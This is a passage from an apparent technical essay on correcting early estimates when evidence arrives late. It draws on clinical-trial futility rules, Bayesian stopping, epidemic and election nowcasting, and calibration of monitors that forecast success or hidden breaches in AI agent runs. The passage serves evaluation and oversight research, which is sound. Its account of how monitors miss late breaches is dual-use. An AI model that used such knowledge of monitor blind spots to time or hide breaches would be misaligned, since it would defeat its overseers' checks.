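The early stops happened at a single look, after half of the deaths. Most of the fall from 90% to 70% would occur even without early stopping, because patients who die in the first three months provide no evidence of a benefit even in a trial that runs to the end. The futility rule adds a further risk.

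Chen also mentions that investigators stopped a trial of a similar drug, tremelimumab, for futility. Because it ended early, the trial could not settle the question as planned, though this doesn't show that the drug would have worked.

### Rules that wait for the right evidence

In 2018, Korn and Freidlin simulated several futility rules for treatments with delayed benefits. Some standard rules missed too many effective treatments, especially when patients joined quickly or the new treatment was worse at first. Fast recruitment is a problem because many patients are still in their first few months when the investigators check the data.

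*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes one of the simplest rules for stopping a trial early, from Wieand and colleagues. Investigators look at the data once, after half of the required deaths, and seriously consider stopping if more patients have died on the new treatment than on the old one. Korn and Freidlin added a second look after three-quarters of the required deaths.

*NPH Futility*, a worked guide to their study, reproduces one of the scenarios. The drug does nothing for three months and then lowers the death rate by about 31% (a hazard ratio of 0.693). The trial stops if the observed hazard ratio is above 1 at either look:

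| Look | Month | Average hazard ratio expected by then | Effective drug stopped by then | Useless drug stopped by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of events | 15.4 | 0.81 | 4.6% | 50% |
| Three-quarters of events | 22.9 | 0.77 | 4.7% | 60% |
| End | 34.9 | 0.75 | | |

The third column is a running average, like the agent's breach rate. It starts close to 1 and falls as more of the deaths come from the period when the drug works.

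The futility rule lowers the chance of detecting the benefit from 90.5% to 88.4%. Some of the trials it stops would have failed anyway. But it also ends 60% of trials of useless drugs early, so the trade-off seems worthwhile in this scenario.

Korn and Freidlin's rule delays the first look until two conditions hold. The trial must have reached half of its expected events, and no more than a third of the events so far may fall within three months of the patient joining. In this scenario, the second condition is not met until about month 20, nearly five months after the ordinary first look. They found that the rule led to almost no missed benefits in the situations they simulated.

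*NPH Futility* also tries a threshold that changes by stage. The trial stops at the first look only if the hazard ratio is above 1.18, and at the second if it is above 0.98. This keeps the chance of detecting the benefit at 90.3%, but it would stop only about 10% of useless drugs at the first look, compared with 50% under the simpler rule.

A monitor for coding agents could similarly wait until most of the steps it has seen come after the first edit. Like the three-month condition, this rule depends on a reasonable estimate of when useful evidence begins to arrive.

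Often nobody knows how long the delay will be. Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated a lung-cancer trial with an uncertain delay in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*. A hypothetical expert gave the drug a 90% chance of working and, if it worked, a 70% chance of a delay, most likely around four months. They used conventional stopping limits and a single interim analysis, varying its timing between 10% and 90% of the planned deaths.

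Between 20% and 30% of trials stopped for futility regardless of when the interim look took place, but its timing affected how often stopping was correct. When the look came at or before 40% of the deaths, a high proportion of the stopped trials would have succeeded. From 60% onwards, stopping was much more likely to be correct. Trials were shortest on average when the look came between 40% and 60%, so the timing that saves the most time is close to the point where mistakes are common.

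### Does it matter why someone stopped?

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the reason for stopping should affect how to interpret the evidence. Suppose an evaluator watches 12 runs of an agent, sees nine succeed and three fail, and wants to know whether the agent's success rate is above 50%.

If the evaluator planned exactly 12 runs, the chance of nine or more successes at a true rate of 50% is 7.3%. If the evaluator planned to continue until the third failure, the chance of needing at least 12 runs is 3.3%. The same 12 results are therefore significant at the usual 5% level only under the second plan.

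For a frequentist, the stopping rule matters because an error rate describes how often a procedure goes wrong over many uses, and two plans with different stopping rules are different procedures. Pocock's table of repeated looks shows how much the error rate rises when an analyst ignores this difference.

Bayesians object that the evaluator's private intentions tell us nothing about the agent. What matters to them is how probable the observed results are under each possible success rate. If θ is the success rate and the decision to stop depends only on results already seen, then

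P(results and stopping here | θ) = P(results | θ) × P(stopping here | results).

The last factor doesn't contain θ, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. Under either plan, an evaluator who starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible, ends with a 95.4% probability that the rate is above 50%.

Frequentists have a strong argument against ignoring the stopping rule. For some common problems, a Bayesian who starts with a completely flat prior gets the same 95% interval as an ordinary analysis. Someone who kept collecting data until that interval excluded the true value would always succeed eventually.

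Many Bayesians answer that a flat prior over an infinite range is not a serious belief. If the agent might have no advantage, the prior should give that possibility some probability of its own. With such a prior, the chance that the evidence ever favours the alternative by 20 to 1 when there is no advantage is at most 5%, by the same inequality that limits false positives in an e-process. A 95% Bayesian interval also contains the true value 95% of the time under any stopping rule, averaged over true values drawn from the prior. Frequentists want that guarantee for each true value separately, including those that are unlikely under the prior.

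Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that, for any prior, the prior probability of the true value divided by its posterior probability is a martingale. This is why the method for shuffled steps works. Someone can choose a prior, update it by Bayes' rule and still get a frequentist guarantee at any stopping time. A bad prior makes the intervals wider but doesn't invalidate them.

The frequentist guarantee is the relevant one for a developer who has promised to stop no more than 5% of successful runs. Someone deciding what to do about a single run may reasonably prefer the Bayesian probability, if the prior is defensible.

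### A Bayesian also has to model the order

Bayesian methods would also mislead the observer at step 600. The ratio of 3,900 calculated earlier is a prior divided by a posterior, so a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and assumes a constant breach rate would find a rate of 4.6% to be 3,900 times less plausible than before. The same Bayesian would give a total of 46 or more breaches a probability of about one in 50 billion.

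The trouble is in P(results | θ), the likelihood, which treats all 1,000 steps as alike. A likelihood that gives the last 400 steps their own breach rate leads to a different forecast, as three versions of the calculation show:

| Assumption about the last 400 steps | Expected total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Same unknown rate as the first 600 | 11 | 6 to 17 |
| A separate rate, about which nothing is known | 206 | 16 to 396 |
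| A separate rate, estimated from 2,000 late steps in earlier runs, 200 of them breaches | 46 | 34 to 60 |

All three forecasts start from uniform priors and use the same six breaches in 600 steps. The first is precise but badly wrong. The second reflects the real uncertainty but is nearly useless, because the early steps provide no information about a separate late rate. The third is useful only if the late steps of this run resemble those of earlier runs, and its range is too narrow if breach rates vary a lot from run to run.

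Salsbury and colleagues build the order into their trial model in a similar way. Up to an unknown time T after a patient joins, the death rate is the same with or without the drug. After T, the drug lowers the death rate if it works. A death before T is therefore equally probable whether or not the drug works, so it doesn't change the odds that the drug works. Since T is uncertain, a lack of early benefit makes it somewhat more likely that the drug is useless, but also that the delay is long.

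At an interim analysis, the investigators use the updated probabilities to draw many possible values for the delay and the benefit, simulate the rest of the trial for each, and count how often it succeeds. They might stop if fewer than 10% of the simulated trials succeed. The calculation accounts for a late benefit only as far as the prior allows for one. In the lung-cancer example, the expert considered a delay of ten months extremely unlikely, so a drug that took that long to work could still look like a failure at the interim analysis.

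## How does nowcasting correct for evidence that arrives late?

An observer who knows how much of the evidence has normally arrived by step 600 can correct for what is still missing. Insurers, epidemiologists and election forecasters do this routinely, because their reports also come in late and in a fairly regular order. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, which means estimating the present total from incomplete reports. It relies mainly on the arrival curve G(t), the share of the eventual evidence that has normally arrived by time t.

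*Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to insurance, where companies have to estimate how many accidents have happened that nobody has claimed for yet. Public health researchers took it up in the 1980s and 1990s for AIDS, which develops long after infection.

### The reporting triangle

Suppose a health department records when each patient fell ill and when the report came in, and every report arrives within two weeks. At the end of week 4, its (invented) records look like this:

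| Week of illness | Reports in the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 24 | 60 | 36 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | | 105 |
| 4 | 32 | | | 32 |

Epidemiologists call this table a reporting triangle because of the empty corner. Going by the last column, the outbreak peaked in week 2 and is nearly over.

But in weeks 1 and 2, only 20% of the reports came in the same week and 70% within one week. With t counted in weeks since the illness, G(0) is 0.2, G(1) is 0.7 and G(2) is 1. The basic correction is

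estimated total = reports so far / G(t).

This gives 105/0.7 = 150 cases for week 3 and 32/0.2 = 160 for week 4, so the outbreak is still growing.

Week 3 is incomplete but still helps to estimate the curve. Over the first three weeks, 259 reports arrived within one week of the illness, and 74 of them (two-sevenths) came in the same week. Multiplying two-sevenths by G(1), which comes from the two complete weeks, gives 0.2 for G(0) again. Actuaries call this step-by-step calculation the chain-ladder method.

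The correction assumes that reports on the newest cases will arrive as quickly as reports on earlier cases did. If the department had hired more staff and G(0) had risen to 0.4 in week 4, the 32 reports would mean only 80 cases, and the outbreak would be shrinking.

### When few reports have arrived

A small G(t) magnifies chance variation. Each additional report raises the estimate by five cases when G(t) is 0.2, and by 25 when it is 0.04. A G(t) of 0.04 is realistic. McGough and colleagues found that only about 4% of dengue cases in Puerto Rico reached the authorities in the week the patient fell ill, because the diagnosis required a laboratory test. For influenza-like illness in the United States, which doctors report from symptoms alone, the figure was over 80%. Dividing by G(t) doesn't help when no reports have arrived, because the estimate is then zero for any G(t).

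Their model, NobBS, handles both problems by linking each week to the one before. It treats the expected number of reports about week w that arrive with a delay of d weeks as a product,

λ(w, d) = C_w × β_d,

where C_w is the expected total for week w and β_d is the share of reports with that delay. Adding up β_0 to β_d gives G(d). The model also assumes that the logarithm of C_w changes from week to week in random steps, whose typical size it learns from the data. If last week's total was about 150, then 160 is more plausible this week than 1,000, even if the first handful of reports points to 1,000. And if no reports have come in at all, the model can still make an estimate from the previous weeks.

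McGough and colleagues used 989 weeks of dengue data and 170 weeks of influenza data to compare NobBS with an older Bayesian method that treats the weeks separately. On dengue, the typical relative error (root mean square) was 60% for NobBS and 114% for the older method, which made no estimate in 45% of weeks and was given a zero for each of those weeks. On influenza, the older method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 6.2% compared with 7.4% for NobBS. But the older method's 95% ranges were so narrow that they never contained the true total. The NobBS ranges always contained it, so they were probably too wide.

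Even NobBS could make large errors on dengue. In one week of August 1998, same-week reports jumped by 16, after changing by an average of fewer than three a week over the previous ten weeks. The model greatly overestimated the total, then corrected its estimate a week later.

The analyst must also choose how many past weeks to learn from. A short window picks up changes in the delays quickly but contains little data. For dengue, a window of five weeks raised the relative error to 738%, while windows of 12 weeks or more gave 60% to 66%. When reports arrive faster, a shorter window can be enough. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* evaluated the same model in spring 2020, when the median delay was two days, and found that two weeks of data worked better than three.

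### Deaths that lag behind cases

A similar delay affects early estimates of how deadly a disease is. Galvani, Lei and Jewell (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, cite the World Health Organization's SARS count for 12 May 2003 of 552 deaths among 7,447 cases, or 7.4%. Some of the patients still in hospital later died, and the organization's final figures were 774 deaths among 8,096 cases, or 9.6%.

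*Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) corrects the early ratio with a "factor of underestimation", which depends on how long patients take to die after their first symptoms. This factor is in effect the average of G(t) over all cases, where t is the time since each patient fell ill.

Suppose 100 patients fell ill two weeks ago, 200 last week and 400 this week, and that 70%, 40% and 10% of the eventual deaths in these groups have happened so far. The factor is

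(100 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.4 + 400 × 0.1) / 700 = 0.27.

If the disease kills 10% of patients, 70 of the 700 patients will eventually die, but only 19 have died so far, so the raw ratio of deaths to cases is 2.7%. Dividing by 0.27, the fraction of eventual deaths that have already happened, corrects it to 10%. The faster an outbreak grows, the larger the share of its cases that are recent, and the lower the raw ratio. When agent runs in a batch start at different times, the correction also has to use the age of each run.

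Researchers can instead leave the unfinished cases out. By 21 January 2020, four hospital patients in Wuhan had died of the new coronavirus and 25 had recovered. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* used these figures to estimate a death rate of 4/29, or 14%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 32%. This method works only if deaths and recoveries come in equally fast. The researchers warned that the formula would overestimate the risk if reports of deaths kept arriving without matching reports of recoveries.

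The choice of formula can greatly change the estimated death rate. In *Estimating Case Fatality and Case Recovery Rates of COVID-19*, Khafaie and Rahim (2021) used data from April 2020 and got death rates of 6.2%, 8.7% and 21.2% from three formulas. The formula that gave 21.2% apparently leaves out unfinished cases, because its death and recovery rates add up to about 100%.

### Correcting an interim pass rate

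An evaluator who averages over finished runs uses the Wuhan formula, with successes and failures in place of deaths and recoveries. Suppose 100 runs start together, and 60 will succeed and 40 will fail. When the evaluator looks, 45 successes and 10 failures have finished, so the interim pass rate is 45/55, or 82%.

If the evaluator knows from earlier batches that 75% of successes and 25% of failures normally finish by this time, each group can have its own correction:

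| | Finished | G(t) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 45 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Failures | 10 | 0.25 | 40 |

The corrected pass rate is 60%, which is right.

A single curve for all runs doesn't work. By this time 55% of the runs have finished, so the evaluator would divide both counts by 0.55 and get 82 successes and 18 failures. The total is correct, but the pass rate is still 82%, because dividing two numbers by the same amount doesn't change their ratio. If G_S and G_F are the curves for successes and failures, then

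observed odds of success = true odds × G_S(t) / G_F(t).

Here the true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio of the curves is 3, so the observed odds are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. The interim pass rate is unbiased only when the two curves are equal.

Without the curves, the evaluator can only say that the final pass rate will fall between 45% and 90%, because any number of the 45 unfinished runs might succeed. Any narrower estimate relies on assuming that this batch resembles earlier ones.

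Chance also affects the estimate. The number of finished failures typically varies by about three, and each one changes the estimate by four runs. The number of finished successes varies by about the same amount, but each changes the estimate by only 1.3 runs. Since the evaluator knows there are 100 runs in total, it is better to rely mainly on the successes. Dividing the 45 finished successes by 0.75 gives 60 successes, a pass rate of 60%, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 11 points for an estimate based on the failures alone.

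### Do successes really finish first?

When a single agent works through many tasks, its failed runs usually take longer than its successful ones. At the start of training in *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a web agent's failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and its successful ones 5.1. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of the SWE-bench software tasks and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer and varied more in length. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent OpenHands averaged 54 steps when it succeeded and 99 when it failed, and the standard deviation was twice as large for failures. A few very long failures can therefore keep an interim pass rate too high until nearly the end.

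The pattern depends on the design of the evaluation, though. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it examined took longer when they failed, by 14% to 112%. But among agents attempting the same task, those that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than those that didn't (39.6). Much of the difference within each agent seems to arise because agents take longer on hard tasks and also fail them more often.

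So an evaluator who runs one agent on many tasks should expect early results to look too good, but early results may look too bad to one who runs many agents on one task. The agents that solved a task may have had longer runs because they are more thorough, so the same-task comparison doesn't show that a single agent's successful attempts at a task are longer than its failed ones.

The rules for ending a run also affect its length. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of the four task sources. The exception was BFCL, a test of tool use that ends a round as soon as the model does something other than call a tool.

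### Replacing finished runs with new ones

Many systems start a new run whenever an old one ends, to keep their computers busy. This gives short runs a further advantage, because a computer that gets a short run is soon free for another.

Reia and Fontanari (2026), in *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes*, calculated the effect for simulations that end in one of two states. In their example, a quarter of the simulations end in the fast state, and these take a fifth as long on average as the rest. Among the very first results, 62.5% are fast. Using more computers in parallel makes this figure more precise but brings it no closer to 25%. Running each computer for longer reduces the bias, which eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the running time.

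They also tried keeping only the first simulation that each computer started:

| Time available per computer | Fast results, all simulations | Fast results, first simulations only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 average simulations | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| 5 average simulations | 28.6% | 25.3% |

Keeping only the first simulations reduces the bias but throws away data. This method gave the more accurate estimate only with more than about 30 computers at the shorter running time and 120 at the longer one.

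Developers who train a model on its own runs also face this bias. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that if mostly short runs finish in time for the first training batches, the model may learn a false connection between length and reward. Solar Open 2's developers generate several batches' worth of runs before training begins, then sort the waiting runs by length and take one from each length group for every batch. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers can limit how many runs from each dataset are in progress at once and discard some of the short runs that finish early.

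The bias may not always be serious. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model on machine-learning engineering, and tasks that failed quickly could have taken up too much of the training. But in two typical training runs, every task's number of training steps stayed within two of the median. This only shows that the model was trained on each task about equally often. The attempts used to train it on a given task could still have been unusually short.

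### A clean first half

Within a single run, the late evidence might be a breach, as in the earlier example of 1,000 steps. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs contain a breach, and in 20% of those runs the breach is visible by the halfway point. The current run is halfway through and has shown no breach. Dividing zero breaches by 0.2 gives zero, which can't be right, but counting runs gives a sensible answer.

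Of 1,000 runs, 100 contain a breach. By halfway, the breach has appeared in 20 of them and is still to come in 80. Those 80 look clean at halfway, as do the 900 runs with no breach, so 80 of the 980 clean-looking runs (8.2%) will have a breach later.

In general, let π be the share of runs that contain a breach. A run with a breach looks clean at time t with probability 1 − G(t), and a run without one always looks clean. By Bayes' theorem,

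P(breach | clean so far) = π(1 − G(t)) / [π(1 − G(t)) + (1 − π)].

With π = 0.1 and G(t) = 0.2, this is 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%. If breaches were equally likely to show at any point in the run, G(t) would be 0.5 halfway through and the answer would be 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. Someone who assumes half the run gives half the evidence would therefore think the risk had nearly halved, when it has fallen by less than a fifth.

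A developer can estimate this curve by taking finished runs that contained a breach and counting how many had shown it by each point. This may take many runs, since breaches are rare. If the breach showed by halfway in 20 of 100 such runs, the 95% interval for G(t) is about 13% to 29%. If it showed in 2 of 10, the interval is 3% to 56%, and the chance that a run with a clean first half contains a breach could be from 4.7% to 9.8%.

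The curve also leaves out faults that never show, such as those in the failed coding runs that ended without an explicit signal. If 15% of breaches never show, a run that looks clean to the end still has a 1.6% chance of containing one.

### How election forecasters model the uncounted votes

On the night of the 2020 US presidential election, anyone following the count in Georgia would have seen Joe Biden fall further behind and then catch up. Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election*, give these figures:

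| Time | Votes counted for the two main candidates | Biden's share |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 p.m. | 281,914 | 47.1% |
| 11 p.m. | 3,291,575 | 45.0% |
| 3:14 a.m. | 4,719,993 | 48.9% |
| Certified result | | Just over 50% |

Late-counted votes in US presidential elections tend to favour the Democrats, a pattern known as the blue shift. Much of the shift probably comes from absentee and provisional ballots, which lean Democratic and often arrive late. But its size and direction vary by state. In 2020, votes counted after the Thursday morning following the election raised Biden's share by 10.3 percentage points in Alaska and lowered it by 3.3 points in New Jersey. A single national correction would therefore have gone in the wrong direction in some states.

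John Cherian and Lenny Bronner built the Washington Post's election-night model to deal with the unrepresentative early count. According to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021), they started from the 2016 results and assumed that any change in the counties that had finished counting would also appear in similar counties that hadn't. The Post's published code, *elex-live-model*, uses demographic data to predict that change.

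Suppose a state has two counties of equal size. Last time, the Democrats won 35% in the rural county and 55% in the suburban one. Tonight the rural county reports first, with 37% for the Democrats, a gain of two points. The forecast assumes the same gain in the suburban county, so it predicts 57% there and 47% statewide, compared with 37% in the raw count. It uses the early votes only to measure the change since the last election, so it matters much less that they come from a Republican area.

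The forecast will still be wrong if the suburbs have changed by a different amount. Cherian and Bronner tested the method on every presidential election from 1992 on and found that its predictions were close to the results. They also showed wide ranges instead of a single number. As the night went on, Biden's range extended much further up than down, because suburban counties that had finished counting had moved towards the Democrats.

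The ranges come from conformal prediction, which sets their width from the model's errors on counties that have already reported. The standard version assumes that the remaining counties are similar. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that this would hold if counties finished in random order. However, eastern counties tend to report first. The 2021 study adjusts the ranges as the count proceeds, while *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives more weight to reported counties with similar populations.

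A later version of the Post's model also uses counties that are partway through their count. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès found that within a state, the error in a partial count is fairly predictable from the percentage of votes counted. They correct for this error and combine the result with the forecast based on finished counties, giving more weight to whichever has been less variable. If their error variances are 1 and 4, the weights are 80% and 20%.

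An evaluator could do something similar with an older model's results on each task. If the new model scores five points higher on the tasks that have finished, the evaluator might assume a similar gain on comparable tasks that haven't. This would correct for easy tasks finishing first, but not for the possibility that failing runs take longer than successful ones on the same task.

### How arrival curves go wrong

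The curves can be very different for a new model. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents that answer chemistry questions using a simulator, in at most 24 steps. The five agents that completed the test had median run lengths of seven or eight steps, but their failures came at very different times. The strongest agents reached the step limit in more than 60% of their failed runs. Some mid-range agents did so in fewer than 10% of theirs, and tended to fail by settling on an answer too soon. Using one group's failure curve for the other would make the estimated pass rate badly wrong.

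Comparing the estimated total with the actual number of runs sometimes reveals the problem. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 runs, a new model is slower, and only 30 successes and 10 failures have finished. The old curves give estimates of 40 successes and 40 failures, or 80 runs in all, so they clearly don't fit the new model. But if 39 successes and 12 failures have finished, the old curves give estimates of 52 and 48. These add up to 100, so the evaluator can't tell from the total that the true pass rate is 60%, not 52%.

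Epidemiologists can let the curve of reporting delays change while they use it. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, let the delays vary over time and by day of the week. They had a steady stream of reports to learn from, whereas a developer with a new model may have only one unfinished batch.

If the evaluator looks after an hour, every finished run in that batch has taken less than an hour. A curve fitted only to those runs reaches 100% at one hour, so it makes no correction. Survival analysis avoids this by treating an unfinished run as one that lasts at least an hour. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach to study when agents take the action that ends an episode, and counts runs where this hasn't happened by step 20 as unfinished.

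This gives one curve for all runs, but correcting a pass rate requires separate curves for successes and failures, and nobody knows yet whether an unfinished run will succeed. Reia and Fontanari point out that, without assumptions about how durations are distributed, results up to a deadline can't determine how the remaining cases will end. The two curves therefore have to come from an earlier batch that ran to completion, with no monitor stopping runs and hiding their outcomes.

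Nobody knows when a run in progress is halfway through. A curve based on step numbers doesn't require knowing this, but it mixes runs of different lengths. Suppose half of an agent's runs take 40 steps and half take 200, and breaches always show three-quarters of the way through, at step 30 or step 150. If breaches are equally common in short and long runs, half of all breaches have shown by step 50, so G(50) is 0.5 over all runs. But a run still going at step 50 must be a 200-step run, where no breach shows before step 150. If 10% of runs contain a breach, this run still has a 10% chance of containing one, but the overall curve would put the chance at 5.3%. The curve should include only runs that lasted at least as long as the current one has so far.

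Asking the agent how far along it is may not help. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents handling customer-service tasks had to report which stage they had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before they had taken any action and 87% to 89% of the time after finishing. In the middle of the task, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time.

### Has anyone tried this on agent runs?

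No published study appears to have tested a nowcast on unfinished agent runs. The corrections to the pass rate and the probability of a breach follow from simple arithmetic, but nobody has shown that agents' arrival curves are stable enough between batches for the results to be useful.

The closest application to AI concerns reports of accidents and misuse. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct counts from a public database of AI incidents for late reporting, media attention and how widely people use the technology. For 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, the average reporting delay was 170 days. They conclude that such models cannot determine the level of risk on their own, and recommend that experts judge it with the models' help. Those data have problems that an evaluation doesn't, since many incidents never reach the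 press, whereas an evaluator knows exactly how many runs have started.

Nowcasting would be easy to test on agent runs, because the test needs only old data. A developer could take a completed batch, hide every result that arrived after the first hour, estimate the pass rate using curves from an earlier batch, and compare the estimate with the true rate. Repeating this with batches from newer models would show how quickly the curves go out of date.

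## How should a monitor's estimate change as a run unfolds?

A monitor that reports a probability of success should already allow for evidence that normally arrives late. We can check this because q_t, the chance of success given the run so far, is a martingale, which means its expected change is always zero. It can still be more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the possible falls are larger. So if the monitor's estimates at step 40 are sound, and we can predict at step 10 that they will be higher on average, the estimate at step 10 is too low.

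### Looking for predictable drift

For any later step s, and any quantity g that the monitor could calculate from the run so far,

E[(q_s − q_t) × g(h_t)] = 0.

The simplest test is to set g to 1 and check that the average estimate over all runs is the same at every step. Another is to set g to the estimate itself and check that the average change is the same for high estimates as for low ones. A developer can also set g to other quantities, such as whether the agent has edited any code yet.

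Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, and a monitor's estimates of success average 0.3 at step 10 and 0.6 at the end. The monitor fails the simplest check, because the average rise of 0.3 can be predicted from the step number alone. Its estimates at step 10 are probably too low because no tests have passed yet, even though that is true of every run at that stage.

The average of the monitor's estimates must include runs that have ended, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose that by step 30, 40 of this agent's 100 runs have succeeded and 10 have failed. Of the other 50, 20 will succeed, so a correct monitor gives them an average of 0.4. The average over all 100 runs is still 0.6, because (40 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 50 × 0.4)/100 = 0.6. The same is true of the estimated chance of a hidden breach. In the earlier example, it falls from 10% to 8.2% in runs that look clean at halfway,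 but the 2% of runs that have shown a breach by then count as 100%, so the overall average stays at 10%.

A failed test shows that the earlier and later estimates conflict, but not which one is wrong. A monitor that sees only the most recent steps may give a good estimate at step 10 and a worse one at step 40, when it can no longer see the useful evidence. Comparing both estimates with the outcomes shows which is more accurate. Passing the tests also proves little, since a monitor that gives every run 0.6 until the end never drifts but doesn't distinguish between runs.

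### Calibrating each stage separately

The remedy for drift is to find out what each score has meant at each stage. Suppose the monitor gives only two scores at step 10, and the developer looks up how 100 finished runs turned out:

| Score at step 10 | Runs | Successes | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 22 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 |

The scores average 0.3 and the corrected estimates average 0.6, as they should. Adding 0.3 to every score would also give the right average, but the two groups' estimates would be 0.5 and 0.7. By the end of the run, the lower estimates would fall by 0.06 on average and the higher ones would rise by 0.06, so the drift would still be partly predictable.

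Each stage needs its own correction. Suppose 50 runs score 0.4 at step 10 and 38 of them succeed, while 50 runs score 0.4 at step 40, when testing has begun, and 20 of them succeed. The score is too low at step 10 but accurate at step 40. A developer who pooled the two stages would find 58 successes among 100 runs and correct the score to 0.58, which is still too low at step 10 and is now too high at step 40.

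Real monitors give many different scores, so developers usually fit a curve. Platt scaling, a common method, uses two numbers, a and b:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(F/(1 − F)),

where F is the monitor's score and p the corrected probability. A score that needs no correction has a = 0 and b = 1. In the example, step 10 has an a of about 1.7 and a b of about 1.4.

Separate curves need more data. With 50 runs per score, the corrected estimate of 0.44 has a standard error of seven percentage points, and later stages have fewer runs. It can help to use a few broad stages, such as before the first edit, between the first edit and the first test after it, and after that test. These stages also match the agent's work better than step numbers do, because one run may start editing at step 8 and another at step 30.

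Correcting only the latest score can leave some drift if the monitor doesn't retain earlier evidence. E-valuator, the sequential test described earlier, avoids this by giving each step's classifier all the scores so far.

### Scoring a whole sequence of forecasts

To compare monitors, a developer needs a single number that rewards good probabilities throughout the run. Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) for finished runs:

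TPS = Σ w_t × S(F_t, Y), summed over steps 1 to T.

F_t is the forecast at step t, Y is the outcome, T is the length of the run, and S is a standard score for a single forecast. With the logarithmic score, S is ln F_t if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F_t) if it fails. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others are negative. The weights w_t add up to 1, and the default ones favour early steps:

w_t = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)).

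For a three-step run, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the run succeeds, two monitors might score as follows:

| Step | Weight | Monitor A's forecast | Contribution | Monitor B's forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | −0.255 | 0.3 | −0.602 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.7 | −0.119 | 0.4 | −0.305 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.9 | −0.018 | 0.9 | −0.018 |
| Total | | | −0.392 | | −0.925 |

Monitor B scores worse because its early forecasts were low. If the run had failed, B would have scored better, with −0.732 against −1.243, so a fair comparison averages scores over many runs.

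On average, no monitor can beat one that reports the true chance of success. If that chance is q at some step, a forecast of F has an expected score of

q ln F + (1 − q) ln(1 − F).

The expected log score has slope q/F − (1 − q)/(1 − F) with respect to the forecast F, which is zero only at F = q. If the true chance is 0.6, an honest forecast scores −0.673 on average and a forecast of 0.3 scores −0.865. Each forecast affects only its own term in the sum and every weight is positive, so reporting q_t at every step gives the best expected total, even though all the forecasts concern the same outcome.

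The proof assumes a fixed run length and fixed weights, but in the experiments Raghu and colleagues set the weights from each run's final length. This can reward forecasts that differ from the monitor's true estimate. Under the default formula, the first step has a weight of 2/11 in a 10-step run and 2/51 in a 50-step run. Suppose successes always take 10 steps, failures always take 50, and the true chance of success at the first step is 50%. The first step's forecast then counts more than four times as much in a success as in a failure, so a forecast of 82% has the best expected score. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem because they are the same however the run ends.

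### Why the usual measures miss the fault

Correcting the scores at step 10 leaves their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The logarithmic score does change, as four sets of forecasts for the same 100 runs show:

| Forecast at step 10 | Lower-scoring runs | Higher-scoring runs | AUROC | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.83 |
| Same forecast for every run | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
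| Original scores plus 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.63 |
| Corrected for this stage | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.67 | −0.62 |

The original scores contain information about which runs will succeed, but when read as probabilities they are worse than giving every run the same forecast.

Another common measure, binned calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and compares each bin's average forecast with its success rate. For agents, researchers often first reduce each run to a single number, such as its average forecast, which can hide drift completely. A monitor that reports 0.3 for the first half of every run and 0.9 for the second half has an average forecast of 0.6. If 60% of runs succeed, its binned calibration error is zero, even though its forecasts are too low early on and too high later.

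Binned calibration also doesn't reward a monitor for telling runs apart. Raghu and colleagues give an example in which half the runs have a 20% chance of success and the other half have an 80% chance. A monitor that reports 50% for every run has no calibration error, just like one that reports each run's true chance.

Applying a proper score to a run's average forecast creates a different problem, because it can reward a monitor for exaggerating. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 at the first step and then moves to 0.7 or 0.3. A monitor that reports these chances averages 0.6 or 0.4. A monitor that exaggerates its second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 averages 0.7 or 0.3, which matches the true chance at the second step and so gets a better expected score.

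In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues asked the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B to state its confidence at every step, then corrected the answers with Platt scaling. They compared both versions with a constant forecast equal to the average success rate:

| Benchmark | AUROC, stated | AUROC, corrected | TPS, stated | TPS, corrected | TPS, constant |
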